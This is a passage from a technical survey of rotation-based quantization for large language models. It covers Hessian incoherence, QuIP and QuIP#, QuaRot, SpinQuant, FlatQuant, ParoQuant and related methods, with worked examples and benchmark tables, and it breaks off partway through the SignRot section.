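Incoherence is also defined for the Hessian, whose eigenvectors are directions in which the weights can change. Each eigenvalue measures how much an error in that direction increases the loss. The Hessian is μ-incoherent if no entry of its unit-length eigenvectors exceeds μ/√n in magnitude, so the directions where errors increase the loss most do not line up closely with any single channel.

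Chee and colleagues proved that this second property limits the error of GPTQ. They first showed that GPTQ is equivalent to their own rounding method, LDLQ. They then showed that no method of the same type, which rounds one column at a time and corrects later columns by fixed multiples of the earlier errors, has a lower average loss. On a grid with a step of 1, the average loss per output is tr(D)/12 for GPTQ and tr(H)/12 for round-to-nearest. Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and D is a diagonal matrix that comes from factoring H. If H is μ-incoherent, then

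$$\mathrm{tr}(D) \le \frac{\mu^2}{n}\,\big(\mathrm{tr}\,H^{1/2}\big)^2$$

where tr H^(1/2) is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues.

Two channels are enough to see why this matters. Suppose they are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1.9 and 0.1, so H is diagonal. GPTQ has no correlation to exploit, and both tr(D) and tr(H) are 2. Rotating the channels with the 2×2 Hadamard matrix gives

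$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the Hessian from the earlier GPTQ example. The eigenvalues haven't changed, and tr(H) is still 2, but tr(D) is now 1.19, within the limit of 1.44 that the formula gives. GPTQ's average loss falls from 0.17 to 0.10, while that of round-to-nearest stays at 0.17. The rotation has created a correlation that GPTQ can use.

Chee and colleagues also proved that without incoherence, the eigenvalues of H aren't enough to guarantee that GPTQ beats round-to-nearest, because H might be diagonal. GPTQ's advantage under incoherence is largest when a few eigenvalues dominate. In OPT models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, most layers had fewer than a quarter of their eigenvalues above 1% of the largest.

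These proofs assume a grid without end points. Chee and colleagues constructed a case in which clipping makes GPTQ do worse than round-to-nearest on an ordinary 4-bit grid. They also designed a variant with a guarantee for finite grids, but they didn't use it in their main experiments because clipping rarely caused problems and the variant takes much more computation.

### QuIP and QuIP# at 2 bits

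QuIP quantizes only the weights. It rotates both sides of each weight matrix, with one random orthogonal matrix for the inputs and another for the outputs. A full random matrix would take about as long to apply as the layer, so QuIP builds each n×n matrix from two smaller ones, each about √n wide. It also rescales the channels, shuffles them, and sets the grid's range from the typical weight size rather than the largest.

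At 2 bits, Llama-2-70B had a perplexity of 123.9 with GPTQ alone and 6.33 with QuIP, compared with 3.32 at 16 bits. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 25% with GPTQ, about the same as guessing, and 54% with QuIP, compared with 60% at 16 bits. QuIP's preparation step helped simpler rounding even more. On OPT-30B at 2 bits, it lowered the perplexity of round-to-nearest from about 41,500 to 12.0, close to the 11.5 of the full method.

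The rotation accounts for only part of QuIP's improvement. On OPT-350M at 3 bits, perplexity averaged over three texts was 42.3 with only the rotation, 32.6 with only the rescaling, and 26.4 with both of these and the adjusted range. QuIP was also slower than GPTQ, taking 81 milliseconds per token on OPT-66B compared with 53.

*QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random matrices with randomized Hadamard matrices, which are faster to apply and guarantee a tighter upper bound on μ. For the weights, the bound grows with the logarithm of the matrix size instead of the square of that logarithm. Storing the random signs takes less than 0.01 bits per weight.

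QuIP# also rounds eight weights at a time. Rotated weights follow a bell curve in every direction, so a group of eight is a point in a roughly ball-shaped cloud. Rounding each weight separately spreads the available points over a cube, whose corners are mostly empty. QuIP# takes its points from the E8 lattice, the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions. Finally, it trains the remaining 16-bit parameters briefly to make up for the rounding. The table shows what each step contributed to perplexity on WikiText-2 at 2 bits:

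| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.12 | 4.57 | 3.12 |
| QuIP | not tested | 13.5 | 5.90 |
| QuIP#, Hadamard rotation only | 11.2 | 7.04 | 4.58 |
| With the E8 lattice | 8.22 | 6.06 | 4.16 |
| With brief training too | 6.19 | 5.35 | 3.91 |

The 16-bit and QuIP figures for the 70B model differ from those above because this test used longer passages. The rotation alone leaves the 7B model with more than twice its original perplexity, so much of QuIP#'s success at 2 bits comes from the other two steps. The accuracy tests covered only common sense and simple science. On the harder ARC science questions, the 2-bit 70B model lost 2.4 points and the 2-bit 7B model lost 5.4.

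### Where the rotations go in a transformer

QuIP# needs two Hadamard transforms for every weight matrix at run time, one before the multiplication and one after. Leaving the activations rotated from one layer to the next would take less computation. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking models by removing rows and columns, showed that this is possible. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to quantize weights, activations and the key-value cache together.

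QuaRot first rotates the residual stream. It multiplies the embedding table, which supplies each token's first row of numbers, by a randomized Hadamard matrix Q. It multiplies every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the input side, and every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the output side. All the layers must use the same Q because each one adds its output to the same running total. QuaRot makes these changes once, in the stored weights, so they add no computation when the model runs. This is called folding, or fusing, the rotation into the weights.

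Normalization could break this scheme. LLaMA-type models use RMSNorm, which divides a row by its root mean square and then multiplies each channel by a learned gain. Rotating a row doesn't change its root mean square, so the division can come before or after the rotation. The gains can't be moved like this, because each applies to only one channel. Take the row (1, 1) with gains of 2 and 1. Applying the gains and then the 2×2 Hadamard rotation gives (2.12, 0.71), but rotating first and then applying the gains gives (2.83, 0). The engineer must therefore multiply the gains into the weight matrices that follow and set them to 1 before rotating. This also removes the gains from the activations, where Raman and colleagues found they were adding channel outliers.

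Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the row's mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the subtraction treats one direction, in which all channels are equal, differently from the others. SliceGPT avoids this problem by moving the subtraction into neighbouring matrices, which leaves an RMSNorm.

The residual rotation takes care of the inputs to the query, key, value, gate and up matrices. The other places need their own rotations:

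- **Values and output projection.** Each attention head outputs a weighted average of value rows. Averaging rotated rows gives the same result as rotating the average, so a Hadamard matrix the size of one head folds into the value matrix, and its inverse folds into the output projection. This spreads outliers only within a head. Each head has its own attention weights, so mixing the heads has to wait until attention has finished, and the chip must do it for every token.
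- **Queries and keys.** Attention compares a query with a key by their dot product, which doesn't change if both are rotated in the same way. But LLaMA-type models first alter queries and keys according to their position in the text, and this step blocks folding. The chip therefore rotates each new query and key after the position step, and the cache stores the rotated keys.
- **Down-projection input.** A rotation can't pass through the element-by-element product of the gate and up outputs. The chip therefore rotates the product for every token, while the inverse folds into the down-projection matrix.

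The down-projection rotation deals with the most extreme values. The −499 in LLaMA-3.2-3B is in a row of 8,192 numbers, so a Hadamard rotation spreads it across the row as a contribution of about 5.5 to each number. However, Jokar reports that *DFRot* (2024) found only a marginal benefit for the few tokens with massive activations.

| Rotation | Numbers it flattens | Run-time work |
|---|---|---|
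| Residual stream | Inputs to query, key, value, gate and up | None |
| Values, within each head | Value cache, and part of the output projection's input | None |
| Across heads | Output projection's input | Every token |
| Queries and keys | Key cache | Every token |
| Feed-forward block | Down-projection's input | Every token |

### The cost of the online rotations

The rotations that run for every token add little computation because they use the fast Hadamard transform, which needs only additions and subtractions. In the four-value example, it first takes the sum and difference of each pair, giving 7.7, 6.3, −0.2 and −0.6. It then combines the two pairs in the same way, giving 7.5, 5.7, 7.9 and 6.9, and halves the results. A row of d values takes log₂ d such rounds. For 4,096 values, that is about 49,000 additions and subtractions, whereas multiplying by a full matrix takes 16.8 million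 multiplications.

The rounds work only if d is a power of two. For other widths, software combines the fast transform with a small known Hadamard matrix. Llama-2-70B's feed-forward block, for example, is 28,672 wide, which is 1,024 × 28.

Ashkboos and colleagues timed 4-bit multiplications on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The Hadamard transform added 1 to 7% to the time for matrices the size of a down-projection and up to 19% for smaller square ones. Even so, the 4-bit multiplications were 2.4 to 4.3 times as fast as the 16-bit ones. For a whole layer, prefill was about twice as fast in LLaMA-2-7B and up to 3.3 times as fast in the 70B model.

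The 4-bit cache always saves memory, but it saves time only when the chip processes many sequences at once. For a single sequence of about 2,000 tokens, the attention step of LLaMA-2-7B took 1.16 milliseconds with the rotated 4-bit cache and 0.71 milliseconds with a 16-bit cache.

### QuaRot's results

QuaRot made 4-bit weights, activations and KV caches (W4A4KV4) workable on the 2023 LLaMA-2 models, without keeping any outlier channels at 16 bits. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity at this setting. Each weight scale covers one output channel and each activation scale covers one token, except in the row that uses group-wise scales.

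| Method | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| SmoothQuant | 83.12 | 35.88 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| QuaRot, round-to-nearest weights | 8.37 | 6.09 | 4.14 | not tested | not tested |
| QuaRot, GPTQ weights | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 | 8.16 | 6.66 |
| The same, in groups of 128 | 5.93 | 5.26 | 3.61 | 7.36 | 5.51 |

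Ashkboos and colleagues emphasize their best result, LLaMA-2-70B, which kept 99% of its accuracy, averaging 76.0% on six tests instead of 77.1%. The 7B model lost 4.2 points and LLaMA-3-70B lost 10.7. In all six tests the model only chooses an answer or predicts a word, so they don't measure whether a rotated W4A4KV4 model can still work through a long problem. The perplexities are probably a little too low as well, since GPTQ's calibration text came from the training part of WikiText-2.

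At 6 bits, LLaMA-2 models lost almost nothing, even with round-to-nearest and no calibration. Rounding the cache also did little damage when the rest of the model stayed at 16 bits. A 4-bit cache raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 5.47 to 5.51, and a 3-bit one raised it to 5.68. Keys were much more sensitive to rounding than values. Perplexity was 5.75 with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, but 8.06 with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values.

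The type of rotation also mattered. When Ashkboos and colleagues replaced the Hadamard matrix in the residual stream with a random orthogonal matrix, LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity rose from 6.10 to 7.45. This is likely because a Hadamard matrix spreads a single large value equally across all positions. The entries of a random orthogonal matrix vary in size, so some positions receive several times the typical share.

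### Combining rotation with GPTQ

The rotation has to come before quantization, because rotating quantized weights would move them off the grid. An engineer folds the gains, rotates the weights, runs the calibration text through the rotated model to compute H, and then applies GPTQ. For LLaMA-2-70B, the rotation took five minutes on one graphics card and GPTQ took another two hours.

Ashkboos and colleagues tested the two steps separately and together, quantizing only the weights, with one scale per output. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2:

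| Method | 13B, 4 bits | 13B, 3 bits | 70B, 4 bits | 70B, 3 bits | 70B, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 6.32 | over 100 | 4.45 | 42.11 | over 100 |
| GPTQ | 5.65 | 9.51 | 3.87 | 5.91 | 25.30 |
| Rotation, round-to-nearest | 5.48 | 48.89 | 3.66 | 5.25 | over 100 |
| Rotation, GPTQ | 5.00 | 5.37 | 3.41 | 3.72 | 5.60 |

At 3 bits, combining rotation with GPTQ brings the 13B model within half a point of its 16-bit perplexity of 4.88, while either step alone leaves it with much higher perplexity. Rotation lowers the crest factor, and GPTQ then makes the remaining errors cancel.

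The benefits of rotation and GPTQ also overlap. On the 70B model at 3 bits, the rotation lowers perplexity by 37 points with round-to-nearest but by only about 2 with GPTQ, because GPTQ alone repairs most of the damage. Testing a new rotation only with round-to-nearest can therefore greatly overstate how much it would help in practice.

A weak GPTQ baseline can also exaggerate the benefit of rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues report that rotation improved GPTQ at 4 bits by up to 2.65 points, on LLaMA-2-7B. Without rotation, GPTQ scored 8.25 on that model, worse than plain round-to-nearest at 6.99, and it failed to run properly at 3 and 2 bits. The 4-bit gains on the 13B and 70B models were 0.65 and 0.46 points.

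## Learning the rotation: SpinQuant and its successors

A randomized Hadamard rotation flattens outliers with almost any choice of random signs, but some choices produce a better quantized model than others. SpinQuant (Liu et al.) rotated LLaMA-2-7B in 100 random ways, quantized each version to W4A4 and measured its average accuracy on commonsense tests. With random orthogonal matrices, the best version scored 13 points above the worst. Random Hadamard matrices mostly did better, but their scores still differed by up to 6 points.

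At 16 bits all these versions compute the same outputs, so a developer can look for a rotation that quantizes well. In the four-value example, the Hadamard matrix lowered the crest factor from 1.99 to 1.12. A rotation made for that one row could lower it to 1 by making all four values about 3.52. But the same rotation has to work for every token, so the best one is a compromise. SpinQuant finds it by training.

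### How SpinQuant works

1. Insert rotations in four places. R₁ rotates the residual stream, and R₂ rotates the values within each attention head, with a separate R₂ for every layer. R₃ rotates queries and keys, and R₄ rotates the input to the down-projection. This is QuaRot's layout without the rotation across heads.
2. Start R₁ and R₂ as random Hadamard matrices and make them trainable. R₃ and R₄ stay Hadamard, because the chip applies them to every token and a learned matrix would lose the fast transform.
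3. Run calibration text through the model with 4-bit activations and 16-bit weights. Measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.
4. Change R₁ and R₂ to lower this loss, leaving the weights alone. SpinQuant does this 100 times, using 800 samples from WikiText-2.
5. Fold R₁ and R₂ into the weights, then quantize the weights with GPTQ.

In LLaMA-2-7B, R₁ and R₂ together have about 17 million entries, 0.26% of the number of weights. Step 3 keeps the weights at 16 bits, even though they end up at 4, so that the rotation is optimized mainly to reduce activation error. GPTQ later repairs much of the weight error but doesn't reduce activation error. The finished W4A4KV4 model averaged 64.0% with 16-bit weights in step 3, compared with 60.9% with 4-bit weights.

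### Staying orthogonal

If R stops being orthogonal, R and Rᵀ no longer cancel, and training would change the original model as well as the quantized one. An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to R, which almost always breaks orthogonality. SpinQuant uses Cayley SGD, an existing method that multiplies R by another orthogonal matrix instead:

$$R' = \Big(I-\frac{\alpha}{2}Y\Big)^{-1}\Big(I+\frac{\alpha}{2}Y\Big)R$$

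Here α is the step size, and Y is computed from the gradient of the loss so that Yᵀ = −Y. Transposing the product of the two bracketed factors therefore changes every Y to −Y, which gives the product's inverse. (The order of the factors doesn't matter, since both contain only I and Y.) Because its transpose is its inverse, the product is orthogonal, and multiplying it by the rotation R gives another orthogonal matrix.

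For two channels, take

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The formula then multiplies R by

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. An ordinary step of the same size would multiply R by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), which stretches every vector by √2. Inverting a large matrix at every step would be slow, so Cayley SGD approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications. A step takes about twice as long as in ordinary SGD.

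The learned rotation beat the best of the 100 random Hadamard matrices, and its starting point hardly affected the result. With round-to-nearest weights at W4A4KV4, random orthogonal matrices averaged 48.3% before training and Hadamard matrices 58.7%, but both reached 61.5% after training. Cutting the calibration set from 800 samples to 128 did not significantly change perplexity.

### With and without online rotations

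R₁ and R₂ fold into the weights, so a model with only these two runs on ordinary software. R₃ and R₄ need special code and some extra time. The table gives average accuracy on eight commonsense tests for both variants, using GPTQ for the weights:

| Model | 16 bits | W4A8KV8, R₁ and R₂ only | W4A8KV8, all four | W4A4KV4, R₁ and R₂ only | W4A4KV4, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 66.9% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 64.0% |
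| LLaMA-2-13B | 68.3% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 60.7% | 66.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 72.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 56.9% | 55.7% | 55.8% | 45.3% | 53.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 63.9% | 61.8% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.6% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 52.6% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.0% | 69.4% | 70.2% | 52.4% | 68.6% |

With 8-bit activations, the online rotations add at most 1.4 points, so the variant without them is usually good enough. With 4-bit activations, they add 6 to 16 points. Only R₄ flattens the input to the down-projection, where massive activations do the most harm, and training R₁ and R₂ can't make up for leaving it out. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also found that on Qwen3-4B, a learned rotation of the other inputs did not remove the need for a good Hadamard rotation at the down-projection.

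Online rotations slow inference modestly. On an M1 Pro MacBook, LLaMA-3-8B took 177 milliseconds per token at 16 bits, 59 at W4A8 without online rotations, and 64 with them.

### How much the training adds

SpinQuant makes W4A4KV4 usable on the older models. On LLaMA-2-7B it scored 64.0%, while SmoothQuant scored 39.0% and GPTQ alone scored 36.8%, close to the roughly 35% expected from guessing. LLaMA-3-8B is harder to quantize. Its score fell by 4.1 points, compared with 2.9 for LLaMA-2-7B, and its perplexity rose from 6.1 to 7.3, compared with a rise from 5.5 to 5.9.

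Most of that improvement comes from rotation itself rather than from training the rotations. Random Hadamard matrices in all four places gave LLaMA-3-8B 63.9%, so training added only 1.6 points there and about 2 on LLaMA-3.2-3B. The SpinQuant paper also reports a gain of 16.2 points on Mistral-7B, but this is probably a mistake. The scores it lists for random Hadamard matrices in all four places on that model, 52.7% and 52.4%, are identical to those of SpinQuant without online rotations at the same two settings.

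The comparison with QuaRot on LLaMA-3-70B has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues give QuaRot with GPTQ a perplexity of 20.2, but QuaRot's own developers measured 6.66. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlatQuant*, reran both methods with the official code and got 6.60 for QuaRot. Their results at W4A4KV4, averaged over six commonsense and word-prediction tests, are a better basis for comparison, though they come from the developers of a rival method:

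| Model | 16 bits | QuaRot, round-to-nearest | SpinQuant, round-to-nearest | FlatQuant, round-to-nearest | QuaRot, GPTQ | SpinQuant, GPTQ | FlatQuant, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 69.8% | 57.7% | 63.5% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 72.6% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.1% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 76.6% | 75.7% | 76.1% | 76.5% |
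| LLaMA-3-8B | 73.2% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 71.2% | 65.8% | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 80.0% | 35.4% | 65.7% | 79.0% | 70.5% | 71.7% | 78.6% |

SpinQuant leads QuaRot by 1.6 to 30 points with round-to-nearest, but by only 0.4 to 2.9 points with GPTQ. GPTQ also shrinks the benefit of rotation itself.

### "Zero-shot reasoning" and long reasoning

The SpinQuant paper calls its average over eight tests "zero-shot reasoning". In all eight (BoolQ, PIQA, SIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets), the model chooses among given answers, so a score of 64.0% against 66.9% is weak evidence about multi-step reasoning.

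Tests of SpinQuant on long reasoning are scarce. *RECAP* (2026), a study of low-bit reasoning models, compares its method with QuaRot and FlatQuant but not SpinQuant. One test appears in an appendix by Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ParoQuant*, who quantized weights and activations to 4 bits with three methods. The 16-bit scores match the paper's figures for Qwen3-8B, so the reasoning column is presumably an average of MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions:

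| Method at W4A4 | WikiText-2 perplexity | Common sense and simple science | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 6.24 | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| SpinQuant | 7.13 | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| FlatQuant | 6.51 | 69.4% | 63.9% |
| ParoQuant | 6.62 | 67.7% | 63.6% |

SpinQuant lost 4.2 points on the short tests and 9.0 on the long ones. The other two methods also lost more than twice as much on the long tests as on the short ones. Half of the long-reasoning column depends on 60 AIME problems, so the gap of about 2 points between SpinQuant and the others could be noise, but a 9-point loss is harder to explain that way. On this evidence, a SpinQuant model at W4A4 can still reason, but noticeably worse than its commonsense scores suggest.

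### FlatQuant: maps that need not be orthogonal

SpinQuant shares one R₁ across all layers. FlatQuant leaves the residual stream alone and gives each layer its own maps, applied after normalization. Since the inverse map goes straight into the next weight matrix, the map P only has to be invertible:

$$Y = XW = (XP)(P^{-1}W)$$

Any invertible matrix can be written as a rotation, then a separate scaling of each channel, then another rotation. FlatQuant can therefore apply SmoothQuant's scaling along any direction, even one that mixes many channels, with the same trade-off between activations and weights. Jokar provides some theoretical support for this extra freedom by describing a statistical model of shared-scale rounding in which the best transform is not a rotation.

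A full-sized P for every matrix would roughly double the work of running the model. FlatQuant instead builds P from two small matrices with the Kronecker product. For a row of 8,192 activations, it arranges the values in a 64×128 grid, then multiplies the grid by a 64×64 matrix along one side and a 128×128 matrix along the other. The two small matrices have 20,480 entries in total, compared with 67 million for a full P, and applying them takes about 1.6 million multiplications per row instead of 67 million.

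Training adjusts the maps, a set of channel scales and the clipping thresholds, one transformer layer at a time, to make each quantized layer's output match the original's. On LLaMA-3-8B, training with 128 passages from WikiText-2 took 0.9 hours and 26 gigabytes of memory on one GPU.

FlatQuant had the best score for every model in the rerun. On LLaMA-3-70B with round-to-nearest weights, it came within a point of the 16-bit model, and GPTQ brought no further improvement. But it isn't clear that non-orthogonal maps deserve the credit. On LLaMA-3-8B with round-to-nearest weights, Sun and colleagues switched the parts on separately:

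| Version | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FlatQuant, maps only | 8.50 | 66.8% |
| Maps and channel scales | 7.95 | 67.1% |
| Maps and learned clipping | 7.11 | 70.7% |
| All three | 6.98 | 71.2% |
| SpinQuant, for comparison | 7.96 | 67.0% |

Without clipping, FlatQuant performs as well as SpinQuant on this model. Nearly all its lead appears when the clipping thresholds are learned along with the maps. Liu and colleagues tried clipping in SpinQuant and saw little effect, but they used fixed thresholds. A fair comparison of the maps would use learned thresholds in SpinQuant as well.

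FlatQuant's maps all run online, but they add less time than QuaRot's Hadamard transforms because FlatQuant combines each map with the rounding in a single GPU operation. On an RTX 3090 with 64 sequences at once, FlatQuant's prefill was 2.30 times and its decoding 1.76 times as fast as at 16 bits. Its five maps per layer reduced the prefill speedup by 0.07, while QuaRot's three transforms reduced it by 0.26. With fewer than 16 sequences, decoding was slower than at 16 bits, both with FlatQuant and with plain 4-bit quantization.

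FlatQuant also helps at 3 bits. When LLaMA-3-8B had 3-bit weights and 16-bit activations, its perplexity was 7.52 with FlatQuant and GPTQ, compared with 13.0 with GPTQ alone. When weights, activations and cache all had 3 bits, FlatQuant's accuracy was 58.5%, about 15 points below the original model's but far above QuaRot's 30.3%.

Results on harder tasks are mixed. In MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades conversations out of 10, the W4A4KV4 version of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the original in mathematics (7.2 against 7.0) but fell from 6.1 to 4.8 in coding. The score of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, fell from 79.8% to 73.3% on AIME 2024, a difference of about two problems.

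### ParoQuant: rotating channels in pairs

ParoQuant mainly targets W4A16, the usual choice for running a reasoning model on a single graphics card. Its developers wanted to keep accuracy over long traces without slowing decoding. AWQ adds no work at run time but lowered Qwen3-4B's MMLU-Pro score from 71.0% to 68.2%. QTIP, a successor to QuIP# that uses Hadamard rotations, was more accurate than AWQ but about 30% slower.

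The building block is the Givens rotation, which turns just two channels through an angle θ:

$$w_i' = w_i\cos\theta - w_j\sin\theta,\qquad w_j' = w_i\sin\theta + w_j\cos\theta$$

If cos θ is 0.8 and sin θ is 0.6, weights of 7 and 1 become 5 and 5. But each output of the layer has its own pair of weights in these two channels, and the same angle rotates every pair. If a second output has weights of 7 and −1, this angle turns them into 6.2 and 3.4. The best compromise is 45 degrees, which lowers the largest weight from 7 to about 5.7.

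A full rotation of 128 channels can require 8,128 Givens rotations, one for each possible pair. In one LLaMA-3-8B matrix with many outliers, Liang and colleagues found that training only the 10% of pairs whose channels differed most in size worked almost as well as training all of them. Their finished method, ParoQuant, uses even fewer, 512 for each group of 128 weights. It applies them in eight rounds of 64 pairs, and no channel occurs twice in a round, so the GPU can rotate all 64 pairs at once. ParoQuant picks the pairs at random rather than by difference in size. Eight rounds can still spread a large value across most of its group, because each round can double the number of channels it has reached.

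Because it rotates so few pairs of channels, ParoQuant also scales every channel to even out their magnitudes. Training has two stages. The first adjusts the rotation angles and channel scales so that each transformer layer reproduces its original output when its input comes from the already quantized layers before it. The second adjusts the weights and the quantizer's scales and zero-points. This resembles layer-by-layer quantization-aware training, so ParoQuant's results are not due to rotation alone.

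On LLaMA-3-8B, perplexity on C4 was 7.10 at 16 bits and 7.56 with round-to-nearest 4-bit weights. Scaling alone lowered the 4-bit figure to 7.40, pairwise rotation alone to 7.50, and both together to 7.35. Adding the second stage lowered it further to 7.27. The second stage without scaling or rotation reached 7.42, which is about half of the full improvement.

ParoQuant lost 0.9 points on average across four reasoning models and the four long tests. It beat AWQ by 2.4 points and QTIP by 0.9. Its lead over AWQ was only 0.9 points on short commonsense tests, which fits the idea that errors build up over a long trace. Decoding was about 10% slower than with AWQ, but LLaMA-3-8B produced 112 tokens a second on an RTX A6000, compared with 45 at 16 bits.

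An outside test was less favorable. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, quantized the weights of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and averaged six tests that require written reasoning or code:

| Method | Average, 4 bits | Average, 3 bits | AIME 2025, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParoQuant | 72.8% | 66.4% | 43.3% |
| GPTQ | 71.6% | 67.1% | 63.3% |
| AWQ | 73.2% | 45.7% | 20.0% |

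The 16-bit model averaged 72.5% and scored 76.7% on AIME. At 4 bits, ParoQuant and AWQ perform about as well as the original. At 3 bits, ParoQuant is far better than AWQ, but plain GPTQ solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems and ParoQuant solved 13. The tests are small, with 30 problems in AIME and 100 questions in each of the others. Some results are strange, such as the 3-bit ParoQuant model's 34% on LiveCodeBench, more than double the original's 15%. But Lian and colleagues found that ParoQuant lengthened the 3-bit model's reasoning traces less than any other method.

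Liang and colleagues changed ParoQuant's procedure for W4A4 because training a whole transformer layer at once often failed to converge with 4-bit activations. They trained one matrix at a time and used GPTQ instead of adjusting the weights by training. They call the W4A4 results preliminary.

### Other things to minimize

SpinQuant's training needs repeated passes through the whole model. Several later methods differ mainly in what they minimize. OSTQuant still trains end to end, but it learns channel scales along with the rotations and compares the quantized model's output probabilities with the original's for the most likely tokens. KurTail minimizes the kurtosis of the rotated activations instead of the model's final loss. According to *DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), kurtosis improves slowly in training because a random rotation already brings activations close to a bell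 curve.

DartQuant minimizes a quantity called the Whip loss:

$$\mathrm{Whip} = \sum_i e^{-|x_i|}$$

Values near zero contribute the most to the loss, so training pushes them away from zero. Rotation can't change the length of the row, so the largest values have to shrink. In the four-value example, the loss is 1.99 before the Hadamard rotation and 0.13 after it.

DartQuant also avoids Cayley SGD. It trains an unrestricted matrix Z with an ordinary optimizer and, at each step, uses QR decomposition to split Z into an orthogonal matrix, which serves as the rotation, and a triangular one. This change made training about 1.4 times as fast.

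*ThinQuant* (2026) minimizes the largest value in any rotated activation row. It picks a small set of calibration activations that could become the largest as the rotation changes. *OptRot* (2025) needs no calibration text because it reduces outliers in the weights.

### Calibration cost and overfitting

Liu and colleagues report that learning the rotations took 30 minutes for LLaMA-3-8B and 3.5 hours for LLaMA-2-70B, but *LIRQuant* (2026) measured up to nine hours with the official code, which recalculates the rotated weights in 64-bit arithmetic and trains on one sample at a time. SpinQuant and OSTQuant ran out of memory on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. Shao and colleagues say that end-to-end training for a 70-billion-parameter model takes hundreds of gigabytes of GPU memory and tens of GPU hours. DartQuant used a tenth of the memory and finished in about three hours on one RTX 3090.

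Shao and colleagues also found that end-to-end training barely reduced the number of outliers or the rounding error in the activations they examined. If so, SpinQuant's lower loss must come mostly from moving the errors to places where they do less harm. Which places those are could depend on the calibration text, and this creates a risk of overfitting. They tested it by calibrating LLaMA-2-7B on three different texts and measuring perplexity on each:

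| Calibration text | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 5.47 | 37.91 | 7.26 |
| WikiText-2 | 5.94 | 45.13 | 8.13 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.02 | 38.24 | 8.13 |
| C4 | 6.05 | 44.99 | 8.02 |

Each model did best on its own calibration text, but the advantage was large only for Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which placeholders replace numbers and rare words. On this text, the quantized LLaMA-2-13B had a lower perplexity than the 16-bit model (49.14 against 50.94), which suggests that the rotation had adapted to the format.

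Results change little when one ordinary training text is swapped for another. SpinQuant gave consistent results on LLaMA-2-7B when C4 replaced WikiText-2, and FlatQuant's average accuracy stayed between 71.0% and 71.2% across three texts. These checks cover only perplexity and short tests, so they don't show whether a rotation trained on Wikipedia articles suits a model that will generate 10,000 tokens on a geometry problem.

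An engineer calibrates a model only once, so a few hours are easy to justify if the gain is real. For LLaMA-3-8B at W4A4KV4, FlatQuant took 0.9 hours to train and scored 5.5 points higher than QuaRot with GPTQ. For LLaMA-2-70B, the gain was less than one point. Training is harder to justify at W4A16. ParoQuant took about nine hours on an Nvidia H200 for LLaMA-3-8B, while AWQ took minutes and did just as well at 4 bits in the test by Lian and colleagues.

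Developers also differ in the methods they choose. Jokar found that some released 4-bit models with SpinQuant rotations and others used AWQ, while the leading mixture-of-experts models released in 2025 and 2026 had their weights quantized to 4 bits with no transform.

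## Matching the rotation to extreme values and to the number format

A Hadamard rotation gives every position a share of an outlier that is equal in size but can differ in sign. In the four-value example the outlier came first, and the matrix's first row contains only plus signs, so all four rotated values were positive. If the 7 is in second place instead, as in (0.7, 7, −0.4, 0.2), the same matrix gives 3.75, −3.45, 3.95 and −2.85, which form two clusters with a wide gap between them.

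An asymmetric grid also has to cover the gap between the negative and positive values. It stretches from −3.45 to 3.95, so its 4-bit step is 7.4/15, or about 0.49. Flipping the signs of the second and fourth values gives 3.75, 3.45, 3.95 and 2.85, which span only 1.1, and the step shrinks to about 0.073. The squared error drops from 0.051 to 0.0003. The finer step accounts for a factor of about 45, and the rest of the drop occurs because these values happen to fall close to the new grid points. Flipping the signs of the matching rows in the rotated weight matrix keeps the layer's output the same. The flips don't help a symmetric grid, because its step depends only on the largest magnitude.

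### SignRot

Gim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SignRot*, worked out when this split occurs. In a row of d activations with one very large value M, each rotated value is M/√d or −M/√d, plus the combined contribution of all the other channels. That contribution behaves roughly like a draw from a bell curve with a variance of

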